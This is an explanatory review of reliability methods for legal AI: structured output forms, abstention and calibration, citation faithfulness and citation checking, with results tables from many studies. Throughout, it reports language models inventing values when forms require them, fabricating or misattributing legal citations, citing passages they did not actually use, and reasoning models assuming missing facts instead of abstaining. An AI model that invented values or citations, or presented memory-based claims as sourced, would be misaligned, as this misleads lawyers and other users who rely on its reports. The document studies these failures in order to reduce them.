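The researchers tested the method on five legal datasets. The table gives results for Mistral-7B, scored automatically from 0 to 100. Faithfulness measures agreement with the supplied passages, and correctness measures agreement with a reference answer.

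| Dataset | Faithfulness, ordinary | Faithfulness, CoCoLex | Correctness, ordinary | Correctness, CoCoLex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 76.3 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 71.1 |
| Australian law | 59.9 | 60.9 | 41.4 | 49.8 |
| Abu Dhabi financial rules | 90.8 | 96.0 | 73.4 | 86.0 |
| European human rights judgments | 89.7 | 92.3 | 52.8 | 60.1 |
| US federal cases | 74.0 | 79.5 | 42.4 | 58.1 |

A legal expert also rated answers to a small sample of 25 questions on human rights judgments. The average rating for faithfulness rose slightly, from 4.24 to 4.44 out of 5. CoCoLex took 1.5 to 1.6 times as long per token as ordinary decoding, although the paper's introduction describes it as adding no overhead.

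CoCoLex encourages copying but doesn't guarantee it. It interferes least when the model's confidence is high, so a high-confidence misstatement may get through. It needs access to the model's internal states, which commercial services generally don't give their customers. The tests used small models that are now old. For most deployers, passage numbers are easier to use and give a stronger guarantee.

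### A template for the loan covenant

In the loan example, suppose the software has numbered the passages in the agreement (A) and the quarterly certificate (C). Three of them matter:

- A-41: "The Borrower shall not permit the Leverage Ratio, tested each fiscal quarter, to exceed 3.50 to 1.00 unless the Lenders otherwise consent."
- C-3: "Leverage Ratio at 30 September 2026: 3.42 to 1.00."
- C-9: "Signed on 12 November 2026."

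The form below follows the specification for the analyst's request. Both outputs satisfy it.

| Field | What the form accepts | Correct output | Faulty output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | A number with two decimals, or "not stated" | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Source of the cap | Passage numbers from the agreement, or "none" | A-41 | A-41 |
| Test frequency | Monthly, quarterly, yearly, other, or "not stated" | Quarterly | Quarterly |
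| Source of the frequency | Passage numbers from the agreement, or "none" | A-41 | A-41 |
| Exceptions and conditions | Passage numbers from the agreement, or "none found" | A-41 | None found |
| Reported ratio | A number with two decimals, or "not stated" | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| Date of the ratio | A date, or "not stated" | 30 September 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
| Source of the ratio and date | Passage numbers from the certificate, or "none" | C-3 | C-3, C-9 |

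Each field for a value should accept more than one entry, so that the model can enter both figures when an unclear clause could set the cap at either.

The form has no place for "close to default", a trend, the spring acquisition or advice about a waiver. The invented "Section 7.11(b)" can't appear either, because no passage has that number.

The faulty output gets past all of this, even though it leaves out the lenders' power to consent and gives the signature date as the date of the ratio. Both dates are in the certificate, so a search for the signature date would find it and seem to confirm the entry. The analyst can catch the missing exception because the software prints the full text of A-41 beside the cap, including the words "unless the Lenders otherwise consent".

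### The dispute over format and accuracy

A strict output format may make a model reason less well. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that models of that time scored lower on mathematics and word puzzles when they had to answer in a format such as JSON, which stores data as named fields and values. Classification scores often stayed about the same or improved, perhaps because a closed list of answers ruled out some wrong ones.

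One cause was the order of the fields. When asked to join the last letters of names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't improve the answer.

In a November 2024 reply for .txt, a company that sells structured generation, Will Kurt showed that the free and structured tests had used different prompts. One prompt included the instruction to "use the tool" but didn't name a tool or mention JSON. With better prompts, the same Llama model scored slightly higher with structured output than with free output on all three reasoning tasks, for example 77 percent against 73 percent on the letter puzzle.

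Castillo's *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024) independently repeated the work and confirmed Kurt's conclusion for Llama. But on a task of tracking shuffled objects, GPT-4o-mini scored 95 percent in free text and 90 percent with an enforced schema. When the prompt included three worked examples, the scores were 93 and 66 percent.

Studies from 2026 show that how much restricting output harms performance depends heavily on the model. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave four models hard mathematics problems and compared free reasoning with a detailed JSON form.

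| Percentage correct | Free reasoning | Reasoning inside the form |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 34.3 |

Much of Haiku's loss came from answers that were cut off at the length limit. GPT-4o-mini's loss remained when it was allowed longer answers. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, fell from 96.2 to 91.0 percent on harder competition problems, so Fan concludes that a form lowers performance most when a task is near the limit of a model's ability.

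Researchers disagree about whether performance losses come from requesting a format or from masking. Lee and colleagues compared the two in six open-weight models. In 36 of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant loss or gain, the change already appeared when the prompt only requested the format. Three newer closed models lost little or nothing from the request. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in its three models. Requesting JSON had little effect, but masking lowered scores by 1.2 to 25.3 percentage points.

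The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, and masking lowered its score by only about 2 points in one and 1.2 in the other. The loss of 25.3 points was for Llama-3.1-8B, which Lee and colleagues did not test. That loss also doesn't contradict the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, because the proof holds the reasoning fixed, while a constraint that applies from the first token can also change the reasoning.

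Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and puzzles. For extracting values from documents, *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that enforcing a schema changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points in the three models tested. A deployer who only wants the cap and the ratio therefore has little reason to avoid a strict form. The risk is greater for comparisons and calculations, so the deployer should test the exact model, form and software together for those tasks. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-nano did well with enforced JSON but lost 59 points on mathematics with enforced XML because it filled the answer field with placeholders.

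### Reasoning first and filling in the form afterwards

Most of the lost accuracy returns if the model works out its answer in free text before it fills in the form. In Fan's experiment, this recovered about 80 percent of Haiku's loss and 87 percent of GPT-4o-mini's. The worst results came when GPT-4o-mini had to submit its answer directly to a software function, which left no room for visible reasoning. It got 10 percent right, compared with 60 percent in free text.

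A deployer can separate answering from formatting by calling the model twice. The first call asks for an answer without mentioning a format, and the second converts that answer into the required form. Lee and colleagues found that two calls significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with a single call for a formatted answer, and significantly reduced it in two. A model's built-in reasoning mode helped in 43 comparisons but hurt in 11. Two calls use roughly twice as many tokens, so they cost more.

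A single call can also combine free reasoning with constrained output. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), an earlier paper by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, the model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token, and then the software begins masking. The later study by the same group reported that this added fewer than 15 tokens.

*Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) uses this method to reproduce source text exactly, but a model that reaches its token limit while still reasoning returns an empty answer. The software has to treat an empty answer as a failure, not as a finding that the document contains nothing relevant.

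For source-bound tasks, letting the model reason freely before it fills in the form brings back the risk of unrequested interpretation. The model may reason that the borrower is close to default, and that view may affect what it enters. The second step, which fills in the form, should therefore receive the original documents as well as the draft, and require a passage number for each value. The software should pass only the completed form to the analyst. Several of these experiments put the reasoning in a field of the form, but that would add a free-text comment box, which the template should not have.

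### False and invented values in a valid form

*The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes the main weakness of templates as "wrong answer, valid schema", meaning that output can fit the template and still be wrong. The problem gets worse when the source is hard to read. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, the best model for images got 67 percent of values right and the best for audio got 24 percent, although most models produced valid JSON at least 80 percent of the time. A neat form based on a scanned contract or a recorded interview may therefore contain many errors.

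A required field can also make a model invent a value. When Usman asked GPT-5.5 in free text about the posts with no visible replies, it invented a public reaction in 2 percent of trials. When the form required a value for sentiment, it invented one in all 40 trials. Ten of the 13 models invented a reaction every time the form required a value. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented none, because it refused to fill in the form. A refusal interrupts the software's process, but it at least alerts someone to the problem.

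Masking can also turn a weak guess into the likely answer. Suppose the loan agreement doesn't state how often the lenders test the ratio, and the model gives "unspecified" a probability of 0.90, "quarterly" 0.08 and "yearly" 0.02. If the form accepts only "quarterly" or "yearly", masking removes "unspecified" and renormalising raises "quarterly" to 0.80. The output doesn't show that "unspecified" originally had the highest probability.

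Whether a model invents a value also depends on the type of field. Usman gave models records of untranscribed customer support calls. When a required field offered only a fixed list of sentiments, GPT-5.5 invented a value in 20 of 20 trials, for example reporting that the customer was frustrated. It never invented the customer's words, because the quotation field accepted free text and the model could write that no quotation was available. A fixed list needs an equivalent option, such as "not stated", though most of the models Usman tested kept inventing reactions even when they had one.

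An instruction may not solve the problem either. The ban on inferring sentiment had worked well in free text, but it made no difference for four of six models once the form required an answer. Usman ran only ten trials per model in this part of the experiment. Even so, a team that adds a form to a tested prompt should test the two together.

Some prompts require models to invent values. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, tells models to enter the first option in a field's closed list when they can't find a required value and the schema sets no default. Under that rule, a model filling in the covenant form would record an unstated test frequency as "monthly".

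## Allowing the answer "the source does not say"

When a document doesn't contain the answer to a question, a model that cannot say so has to invent one. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention as any reply that avoids a definite answer, including one that answers part of the question and points out what is missing. In one of its examples, a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight.

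Although the form in the loan example accepts "not stated", a model may still enter a value that the documents don't contain, or enter "not stated" when they do contain one. A more cautious model usually invents fewer answers but more often abstains needlessly, so the deployer has to decide how many errors of each kind to accept.

When a system doesn't answer, it should also say why. "Not stated" is a finding about the loan agreement, and a reader may rely on it. If a page was illegible or a search returned nothing, the system should report that instead, because the agreement may still contain the answer.

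### Confidence, calibration and thresholds

A system can abstain whenever its confidence in an answer falls below a set threshold. This works only if the confidence figures indicate how likely an answer is to be right. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. To measure calibration error, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

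A model's confidence figures need to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, as well as calibrated. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

The best confidence threshold for answering depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose that either the model's candidate answer is right or the source does not say, and that a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a needless abstention. The model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above *k*/(*k* + 1), by the same arithmetic as in the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. That threshold is 50 percent if the two errors are equally harmful, 83 percent if *k* is 5 and 91 percent if *k* is 10.

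A longer answer has no single probability of being right, so a system needs another measure. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes AVA, a research assistant that answers questions from World Bank reports. A separate model compares each sentence of a draft with the evidence and scores the share of claims that the documents support and how well independent sources agree. AVA abstains if either score is too low or there is too little evidence for a full answer.

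### When the right legal authority is missing

Demir tested abstention on a task that lawyers face whenever they cite a case, using 5,314 questions from CaseHOLD, a larger dataset built from US court opinions. Each question quotes a passage that cites an earlier case but leaves out the court's short description of what that case decided (its holding). The model has to pick the missing holding from five candidates.

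Demir added a sixth option, that none of the holdings was right. In 1,670 questions, Demir also replaced the right holding with a similarly worded one from another case, which made "none" the correct answer. In one of these, a court had cited *In re Bernal* while refusing to create a new remedy in hindsight. All six text-generating language models in the test chose the replacement, an unrelated case's holding about late claims.

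The test also included four decision models. A decision model answers a closed question by returning a probability for each option instead of writing text. TypeSafe released the first one, Jev, in September 2026 and trains it to make its probabilities match actual outcomes. A form with a closed list also limits a model to set options, but it normally records only the chosen option. A decision model also gives the probabilities of the others, so a deployer can set a threshold on the probability of "none".

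| Model | Type | Chose a holding when none was right (percent) | Abstained when the right holding was listed (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30.1 | 26.2 |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0 | 9.5 |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8 | 4.2 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6 | 7.0 |
| Mistral Small | Generative | 65.1 | 7.7 |
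| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6 | 2.1 |

On questions with no correct holding, the generative models still chose a holding 38 to 86 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for Jev. But Jev also abstained on 26 percent of the questions that had a correct answer, while every generative model abstained on less than 8 percent of them.

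Gemini wrongly chose a holding less often than three of the four decision models, so decision models were not more cautious as a group. When Demir adjusted pplx-decider's threshold so that it abstained needlessly as often as Gemini, Gemini recognised 62.2 percent of the questions without a right answer and pplx-decider recognised 57.7 percent. The main advantages of a decision model are an adjustable threshold and a low price. Gemini cost $0.66 per 1,000 questions and pplx-decider about one cent.

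Generative models can state a confidence too, but the figure may mislead. In a 1,000-question pilot, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna for an answer and a confidence level. When no holding was right, it still chose one 60 percent of the time, with an average confidence of 91 percent. Its calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models. Rejecting answers below 90 percent confidence still removed many of the wrong choices, but a deployer needs questions with known answers to find a cut-off that works.

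Decision models can be overconfident as well. Demir cites other studies from 2026 in which the models' calibration changed with the wording of a question and Jev's confidence stayed high even when it received no relevant information.

All six generative models were small and cheap, and Demir ran them at the lowest reasoning setting above none (GPT-4o-mini has no such setting), so the rates may not apply to the strongest models or to higher settings. The test also covers only one way for an authority to be missing. In practice, a case may have been overruled, come from the wrong jurisdiction or not exist.

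A law firm that cannot send client documents to an outside service could run a similar check on its own computers. Demir trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to reproduce Jev's probabilities. Training took about 90 minutes on one workstation. The model chose a wrong holding in 31.2 percent of the questions that had no correct holding, and abstained in 24.6 percent of the questions that had one. Both rates were close to Jev's. Training also reduced the model's calibration error from 0.504 to 0.025.

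### What caution costs

Demir compares systems by adding up the cost of their errors:

cost = *k* × wrong citations + needless reviews

A needless review happens when the system sends a person a question even though the right holding was on the list. The table applies the rule to 1,000 questions, 310 of which have no right answer, roughly the share in Demir's test. It compares Jev with Gemini, the most cautious generative model.

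| Per 1,000 questions | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations when no holding was right | 37.8% × 310 = 117.2 | 30.1% × 310 = 93.3 |
| Needless reviews | 4.2% × 690 = 29.0 | 26.2% × 690 = 180.8 |
| Cost if *k* = 1 | 146 | 274 |
| Cost if *k* = 5 | 615 | 647 |
| Cost if *k* = 10 | 1,201 | 1,114 |

Jev avoids 23.9 wrong citations but adds 151.8 needless reviews. It is therefore the better choice if a wrong citation is more than about 6.4 times as bad as a needless review (151.8 ÷ 23.9).

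This sum leaves out wrong choices made when the right holding was on the list. The published accuracy figures imply about 70 of these per 1,000 questions for Gemini and 87 for Jev. Including them brings the total to about 187 wrong citations for Gemini and 180 for Jev, so Jev avoids only about 7 and the break-even point rises to more than 20. A more exact figure would mean little, because rounding in the published rates can considerably change such a small difference.

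Demir knows of no measured value of *k* for legal research. With a needless review, a lawyer loses the time it takes to look something up, while a wrong citation in a filing can lead to sanctions, so *k* could easily exceed 20 for a court brief. For a research note that a colleague will check line by line, *k* could be close to 1.

The rule also assumes that someone follows up every abstention. In the loan example, the faulty form had "none found" under exceptions and conditions, although the agreement let the lenders lift the cap. A reader who took that entry as a finding would treat the cap as absolute. A false "none found" can do as much harm as an invented value, and the deployer should penalize it more heavily in fields where the reader will rely on it.

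### Accepting an answer only when two models agree

Combining models reduced errors more efficiently than switching from Gemini to Jev. Demir tested a gate that accepts Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider chooses the same option, and sends every other question to a person. On 3,720 of the questions, the gate cut wrong citations from 18.4 to 9.4 percent and raised needless reviews from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. The wrong citations include cases where the right holding was on the list but another was chosen. By the same cost rule, the gate is worth using once a wrong citation costs about 1.1 times as much as a needless review.

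On its own, pplx-decider wrongly chose a holding more often than Gemini did. It was still useful as a second opinion because the two models often made different mistakes. Running it added only about 1 percent to the cost of using Gemini.

Besides doing needless reviews, a lawyer also has to find an authority for the questions that the system rightly left unanswered. Demir's figures imply that the gate would return at least a third of all questions without a holding, compared with less than a quarter for Gemini alone. That share would be lower in a practice where the right authority is usually among the candidates.

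A deployer can make the combination stricter. When Demir set *k* at 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half the questions to review and reduced wrong citations to about 2 percent or less. Two models can still agree on the same wrong holding, so the lawyer has to read the cited case even when they agree.

### Asking for authorities without a search tool

Abstention matters even more when a model has no documents to work from. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested whether 21 models could supply legal authorities from memory, using about 24,000 tasks built from 1,000 US court opinions. In two of the five task types, the model had to list the authorities the court had cited, either from a description of the legal problem or with some of the citations already given.

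The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.80 and 6.35 out of 100 on the two types. Across these tasks and a third, which asked models to identify a case from an anonymised description, 20 of the 21 models named a specific case or citation instead of admitting uncertainty in more than 94 percent of their low-scoring answers. The exception, GPT-5-mini, did so in 89 percent.

These figures overstate how often the models invented authorities. The scoring accepted only authorities cited in the original opinion, so a real and relevant case could count as wrong. The prompt also told the models to list citations directly, which discouraged them from abstaining. Most of the models are now at least a year old.

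The researchers then told three small models not to guess and to say when they could not verify a citation. Llama-3.1-8B abstained in 37.3 percent of its low-scoring answers and Qwen3-14B in 30.1 percent, but Mistral-7B did so in only 1.7 percent. All three still gave almost no correct citations. An instruction to abstain can prevent some false citations, but it doesn't help a model find the right ones, so a legal research system also needs a search tool.

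### Reasoning models and missing information

Letting a model reason before it fills in a form can recover lost accuracy, as the experiments on templates showed, but it may make the model less likely to enter "not stated". Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They also compared two open-weight reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. When the models should have declined to answer, the reasoning versions did so 24 percent less on average.

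The decline appeared even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. Letting one model reason for longer raised its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. The researchers suspect the cause is training that rewards only correct answers, which is similar to the scoring that rewards guessing. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many needless abstentions.

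Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but later studies have found similar problems. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared open-weight reasoning models from six families with ordinary versions and with people. The reasoning models abstained less reliably than either, even though they were told that information might be missing. They typically identified the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning, then continued. If a question left out the number of students on a campus, a model might assume a common figure and calculate with it. A model that assumes quarterly testing because most loan agreements require it would make the same mistake.

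*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found that raising GPT-5.4's reasoning level reduced abstention. The study tested instructions to robots, such as requests involving missing objects, so it provides little evidence about documents, but it suggests that the problem is not limited to small open-weight models.

Training can reduce the problem. Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded four small models for stopping soon after they identified missing information. Correct abstentions rose by roughly 15 percentage points, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to abstain and explain what was missing. The model matched or beat much larger models on unanswerable questions. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) needed only one unanswerable question to train a model to imitate a copy of itself that had been given a two-sentence instruction to abstain.

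Deployers of a commercial model usually can't retrain it this way, but they can compare its reasoning settings on documents with the answer removed. The setting that gives the most accurate values may not be the best at recognising when a value is missing.

### Whether people keep using a system that abstains

The main objection to abstention is that if a system says "I don't know" too often, people may ignore it or switch to one that guesses, and the organisation then loses the protection it wanted.

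Over 2,200 people in 116 countries used AVA for real work in a 2025 trial. When its library held about 50 reports, AVA abstained on 40 to 70 percent of questions. After the library grew to more than 4,000 reports, the rate fell below 10 percent and stayed there. This suggests that adding relevant documents can make a system more useful without lowering its standard of evidence.

Most of the 20 users whom Karnatak and colleagues interviewed welcomed the abstentions, and some treated them as a sign of a gap in the research. Two saw them as a limitation, and one of those two said they would turn to Google after repeated abstentions. About 73 percent of all users never came back after their first session, but that figure doesn't show how many left because of an abstention. People who agree to an interview may also like a tool more than those who abandon it.

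Experiments with the general public support the objection more strongly. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions with true answers, false answers or refusals. Participants rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones but were still more satisfied with the false answers than with refusals.

Giving a reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5 when two of the 18 responses were refusals. With four refusals, the increase was small and not statistically significant. Participants did not consider the remaining answers more accurate when a system sometimes refused, but they had little reason to, because half of those answers were false in every version. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people respond when refusing makes the other answers more reliable.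 Participants also had nothing at stake, unlike a lawyer who has to sign a brief.

Abstention may make people who consider themselves experts more willing to take advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. For roughly half of them, the adviser withheld advice on two of the first six decisions. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the adviser's recommendation on the last two.

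| Percentage who accepted the advice | Adviser always answered | Adviser sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial expertise highly | 38.2 | 53.3 |
| Everyone else | 73.4 | 68.1 |

The fall among everyone else was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two groups' responses was. Abstention mainly prevented a decline, since self-rated experts who received advice every time became less willing to follow it as the experiment went on, even though it was always sound. They also reported more mental effort than those whose adviser sometimes abstained. The paper relates this to earlier findings that clinicians accept fewer recommendations when a system produces too many.

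The adviser abstained at random, so the benefit did not come from withholding bad advice. The participants were online volunteers rather than finance professionals, and accepting good advice is not the same as checking whether advice is good. Even so, the result weakens the claim that professionals will necessarily override a system that abstains.

A deployer can make abstentions less frustrating by telling the user what the system searched, what it did not find and where to look next. AVA's users asked for this kind of help, including suggestions for narrowing a question. But user satisfaction is a poor basis for setting the threshold for abstaining, because participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues preferred a false answer to none.

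## Requiring citations and checking that they support the claim

A system that can answer "not stated" still has to show where its other answers come from. The usual method is to require a citation for every claim. A citation shows the reader where to look, but a model can cite a real source that does not support the claim.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Most systems that cite documents use retrieval-augmented generation. Software first cuts the documents into short passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, a search program picks the passages that match it best, by shared words, similar meaning or both. The system numbers those passages and puts them in the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer that cites them by number. The answer may still include material from the model's training.

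The search can also return passages from the wrong document. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues, 2025) tested a standard search on confidentiality agreements in a pool of 362 documents. More than 95 percent of the passages it returned came from the wrong document, probably because such agreements are nearly identical apart from names and dates.

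A bank with hundreds of similar loan agreements runs the same risk. The system could quote and cite another borrower's cap accurately, so the claim would match the cited passage but the answer would be wrong. The simplest protection is to restrict the search to the right agreement. Where that isn't possible, a deployer can start each passage with a short summary of the document it comes from. Reuter and colleagues found that summaries of about 150 characters greatly reduced retrieval from the wrong document, though many such errors remained for confidentiality agreements and privacy policies. General summaries worked better than ones designed with legal experts.

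### Citations added during writing or afterwards

A model can add citations as it writes, or a program can add them to a finished draft, usually by searching for a passage that matches each sentence. Some programs instead trace the sentence through the model's internal signals, as *C²-Cite* (2026) explains. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared citing during writing with citing afterwards on four datasets and found a consistent trade-off between how much of an answer had citations and how often the citations were correct. The quality of the search mattered most in both cases.

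When a model writes an answer and then searches for a passage to cite, the answer may not have been based on that passage. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced what the model wrote. If a model answers from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then picks a document that agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful. A reader would see the same output if the model had taken the answer from the document, which would make the citation faithful.

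Having a model cite sources as it writes doesn't guarantee that the citations reflect the sources it used, either. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to cite its sources. They copied a few words of an answer into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, then asked the question again. When the same statement reappeared, the model cited the altered passage in 57 percent of cases.

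Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found lower rates. On three question sets based on Wikipedia, 9 to 15 percent of citations moved to the altered passage, compared with 3 percent on a set based on web pages. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

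These experiments show that a few matching words can redirect a citation, but they don't show where the answer came from. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested that more directly by replacing a fact in the retrieved passages, typically a date, with a false one and asking the question again. A model that gave the false version had used the passages, while one that repeated the original had answered from memory.

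When researchers changed a date in the passages given to six small open-weight models, 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the claims they could classify came from the models' memory. The rate depended on the size of the change. For a model with 14 billion parameters, it was 8.5 percent when the date moved by two to five years and 17.6 percent when it moved by 120 to 200 years. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 percent of the claims from memory still had a citation. An automated checker trained to judge whether one text supports another did no better than chance at identifying those claims, even though the passages contradicted them.

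A correct citation in a court filing or credit memo lets a reader verify the claim, even if the model produced the claim from memory rather than from the cited passage. But a model that writes from memory may leave out a qualifier in the passage, or cite a source even though no passage supports the claim. Deployers should therefore use citations to check claims, without assuming that they show how the model reached its answer.

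### Tests of legal research systems

The best-known test of commercial legal research tools is *Hallucination-Free?*, by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford. In that study, tools that used retrieval-augmented generation hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The researchers registered their plan in advance, and vendors had marketed some of the tools as hallucination-free, as Demir points out. The study first appeared in 2024, so its figures describe products from that time.

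A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the AI tools in Westlaw and Lexis often cite cases that don't stand for the principles claimed. For example, a tool might describe how Missouri courts treat temporary insanity and cite a decision that doesn't support the description. This is one lawyer's experience and gives no error rate.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) provides newer figures, but for eight systems assembled by researchers rather than commercial products. The systems answered 317 questions about the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and a national civil code in French. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support.

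| Model | GDPR, keyword search | GDPR, search by meaning | Civil code, keyword search | Civil code, search by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 36.2 | 8.3 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 | 20.1 | 15.5 | 9.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1 | 21.5 | 41.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 32.1 |

GPT-5 did better with keyword search on both sets of law, while GPT-4 did better with search by meaning. Deployers therefore can't assume that the best search method and the best model, chosen separately, will work well together. Long answers also contain more claims that could lack support, even when the rate of unsupported claims is low. With keyword search, GPT-5 made about 18 claims per answer on the GDPR, and only 1.5 percent of them lacked support.

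Das and colleagues also report separate rates for contradicted claims, but several of those rates are higher than the totals that should include them. Their split between contradicted and merely unsupported claims is therefore unreliable.

Giving a system more sources to search can make its citations worse. In *LegalCiteTrust*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) had systems write 72 research reports on Chinese law. They scored each citation on whether the source existed, whether the report described it faithfully and whether it supported the claim, then multiplied the three scores, so a citation that failed completely on one point scored zero. When a Qwen model that could search statutes was also allowed to search court cases, its score for the amount of legal evidence rose from 0.34 to 0.49. Its average citation score fell from 0.80 to 0.74 because it had more authorities to misdescribe or misapply.

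### Existence, quotation and support

A citation can fail in three ways that need different checks.

| Check | Question | Failure in the loan example | Who or what can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Is there such a source? | "Section 7.11(b)", which is not in the agreement | Software with a complete index |
| Quotation | Do the quoted words appear at the cited place? | A quotation of A-41 that leaves out "unless the Lenders otherwise consent" without marking the gap | Software with the full text |
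| Support | Does the passage support the claim? | "The borrower is close to default (A-41)" | A qualified reader, with a model's help |

A check that a cited source exists has to confirm that all parts of the citation refer to the same source. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The decision at 995 F.2d 348 is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, so a search for the number alone would find a real case and miss the error.

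This check is still necessary with newer models. Liu and colleagues asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents. The share of citations that were invented or had the wrong case name fell from about 25 percent in early models to 1.23 percent in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

A citation missing from a database may still be genuine. In the same study, looking up 132 genuine citations in CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions, returned no match. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9 percent of them. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25 percent and confirmed many of the others through further searches.

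A citation check can also accept an invented case as real. In 2023 the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached one of the decisions ChatGPT had invented to the sanctions order. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both briefly loaded the invented decision's full text, with links to the other invented cases it cited. Software should therefore look for a decision's own entry, because its name or text may also appear in an order that identifies it as fake.

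Software can check a quotation by comparing it with the source character by character. It has to allow for line breaks, scanning errors, and the brackets and ellipses that lawyers use to mark changes. It should show these changes to a reader, since the words omitted at an ellipsis can include an exception.

Checking only that cited sources exist leaves many bad citations in place. Li and colleagues gave a model feedback on its draft reports and asked it to revise them. Feedback on whether the sources existed raised the average citation score from 0.74 to 0.81. Adding feedback on whether the reports described the sources accurately and whether the sources supported the claims raised it to 0.89. The revised reports contained somewhat less legal evidence. The same scoring method supplied the feedback and graded the result, so part of the gain may come from changes that raised the score without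 improving the citations.

### How well models check support

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, used citations from US court opinions and legal briefs to test whether models can tell when a real authority doesn't support a statement. For each citation, a model received the paragraph containing it and the text of the cited page, or the whole decision if the citation gave no page. The model had to say whether the source supported the statement and explain why.

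Verma altered real citations to create errors. Some alterations replaced the cited case with one from an unrelated document, and others with another case cited in the same document. The subtlest changed only the page number in a pinpoint citation (one that names the page relied on), so that it led to the wrong part of the case.

A checker's recall is the share of errors that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of correct citations that it flags. The fourteen model configurations had a recall of 93 to 100 percent when the replacement came from an unrelated document. When only the page had changed, recall was 37 to 61 percent for court opinions and 52 to 83 percent for briefs. The table gives results for seven configurations.

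| Percentage | Recall, page changed (opinions) | False positive rate (opinions) | Recall, page changed (briefs) | False positive rate (briefs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6 | 34.9 | 79.6 | 50.8 |
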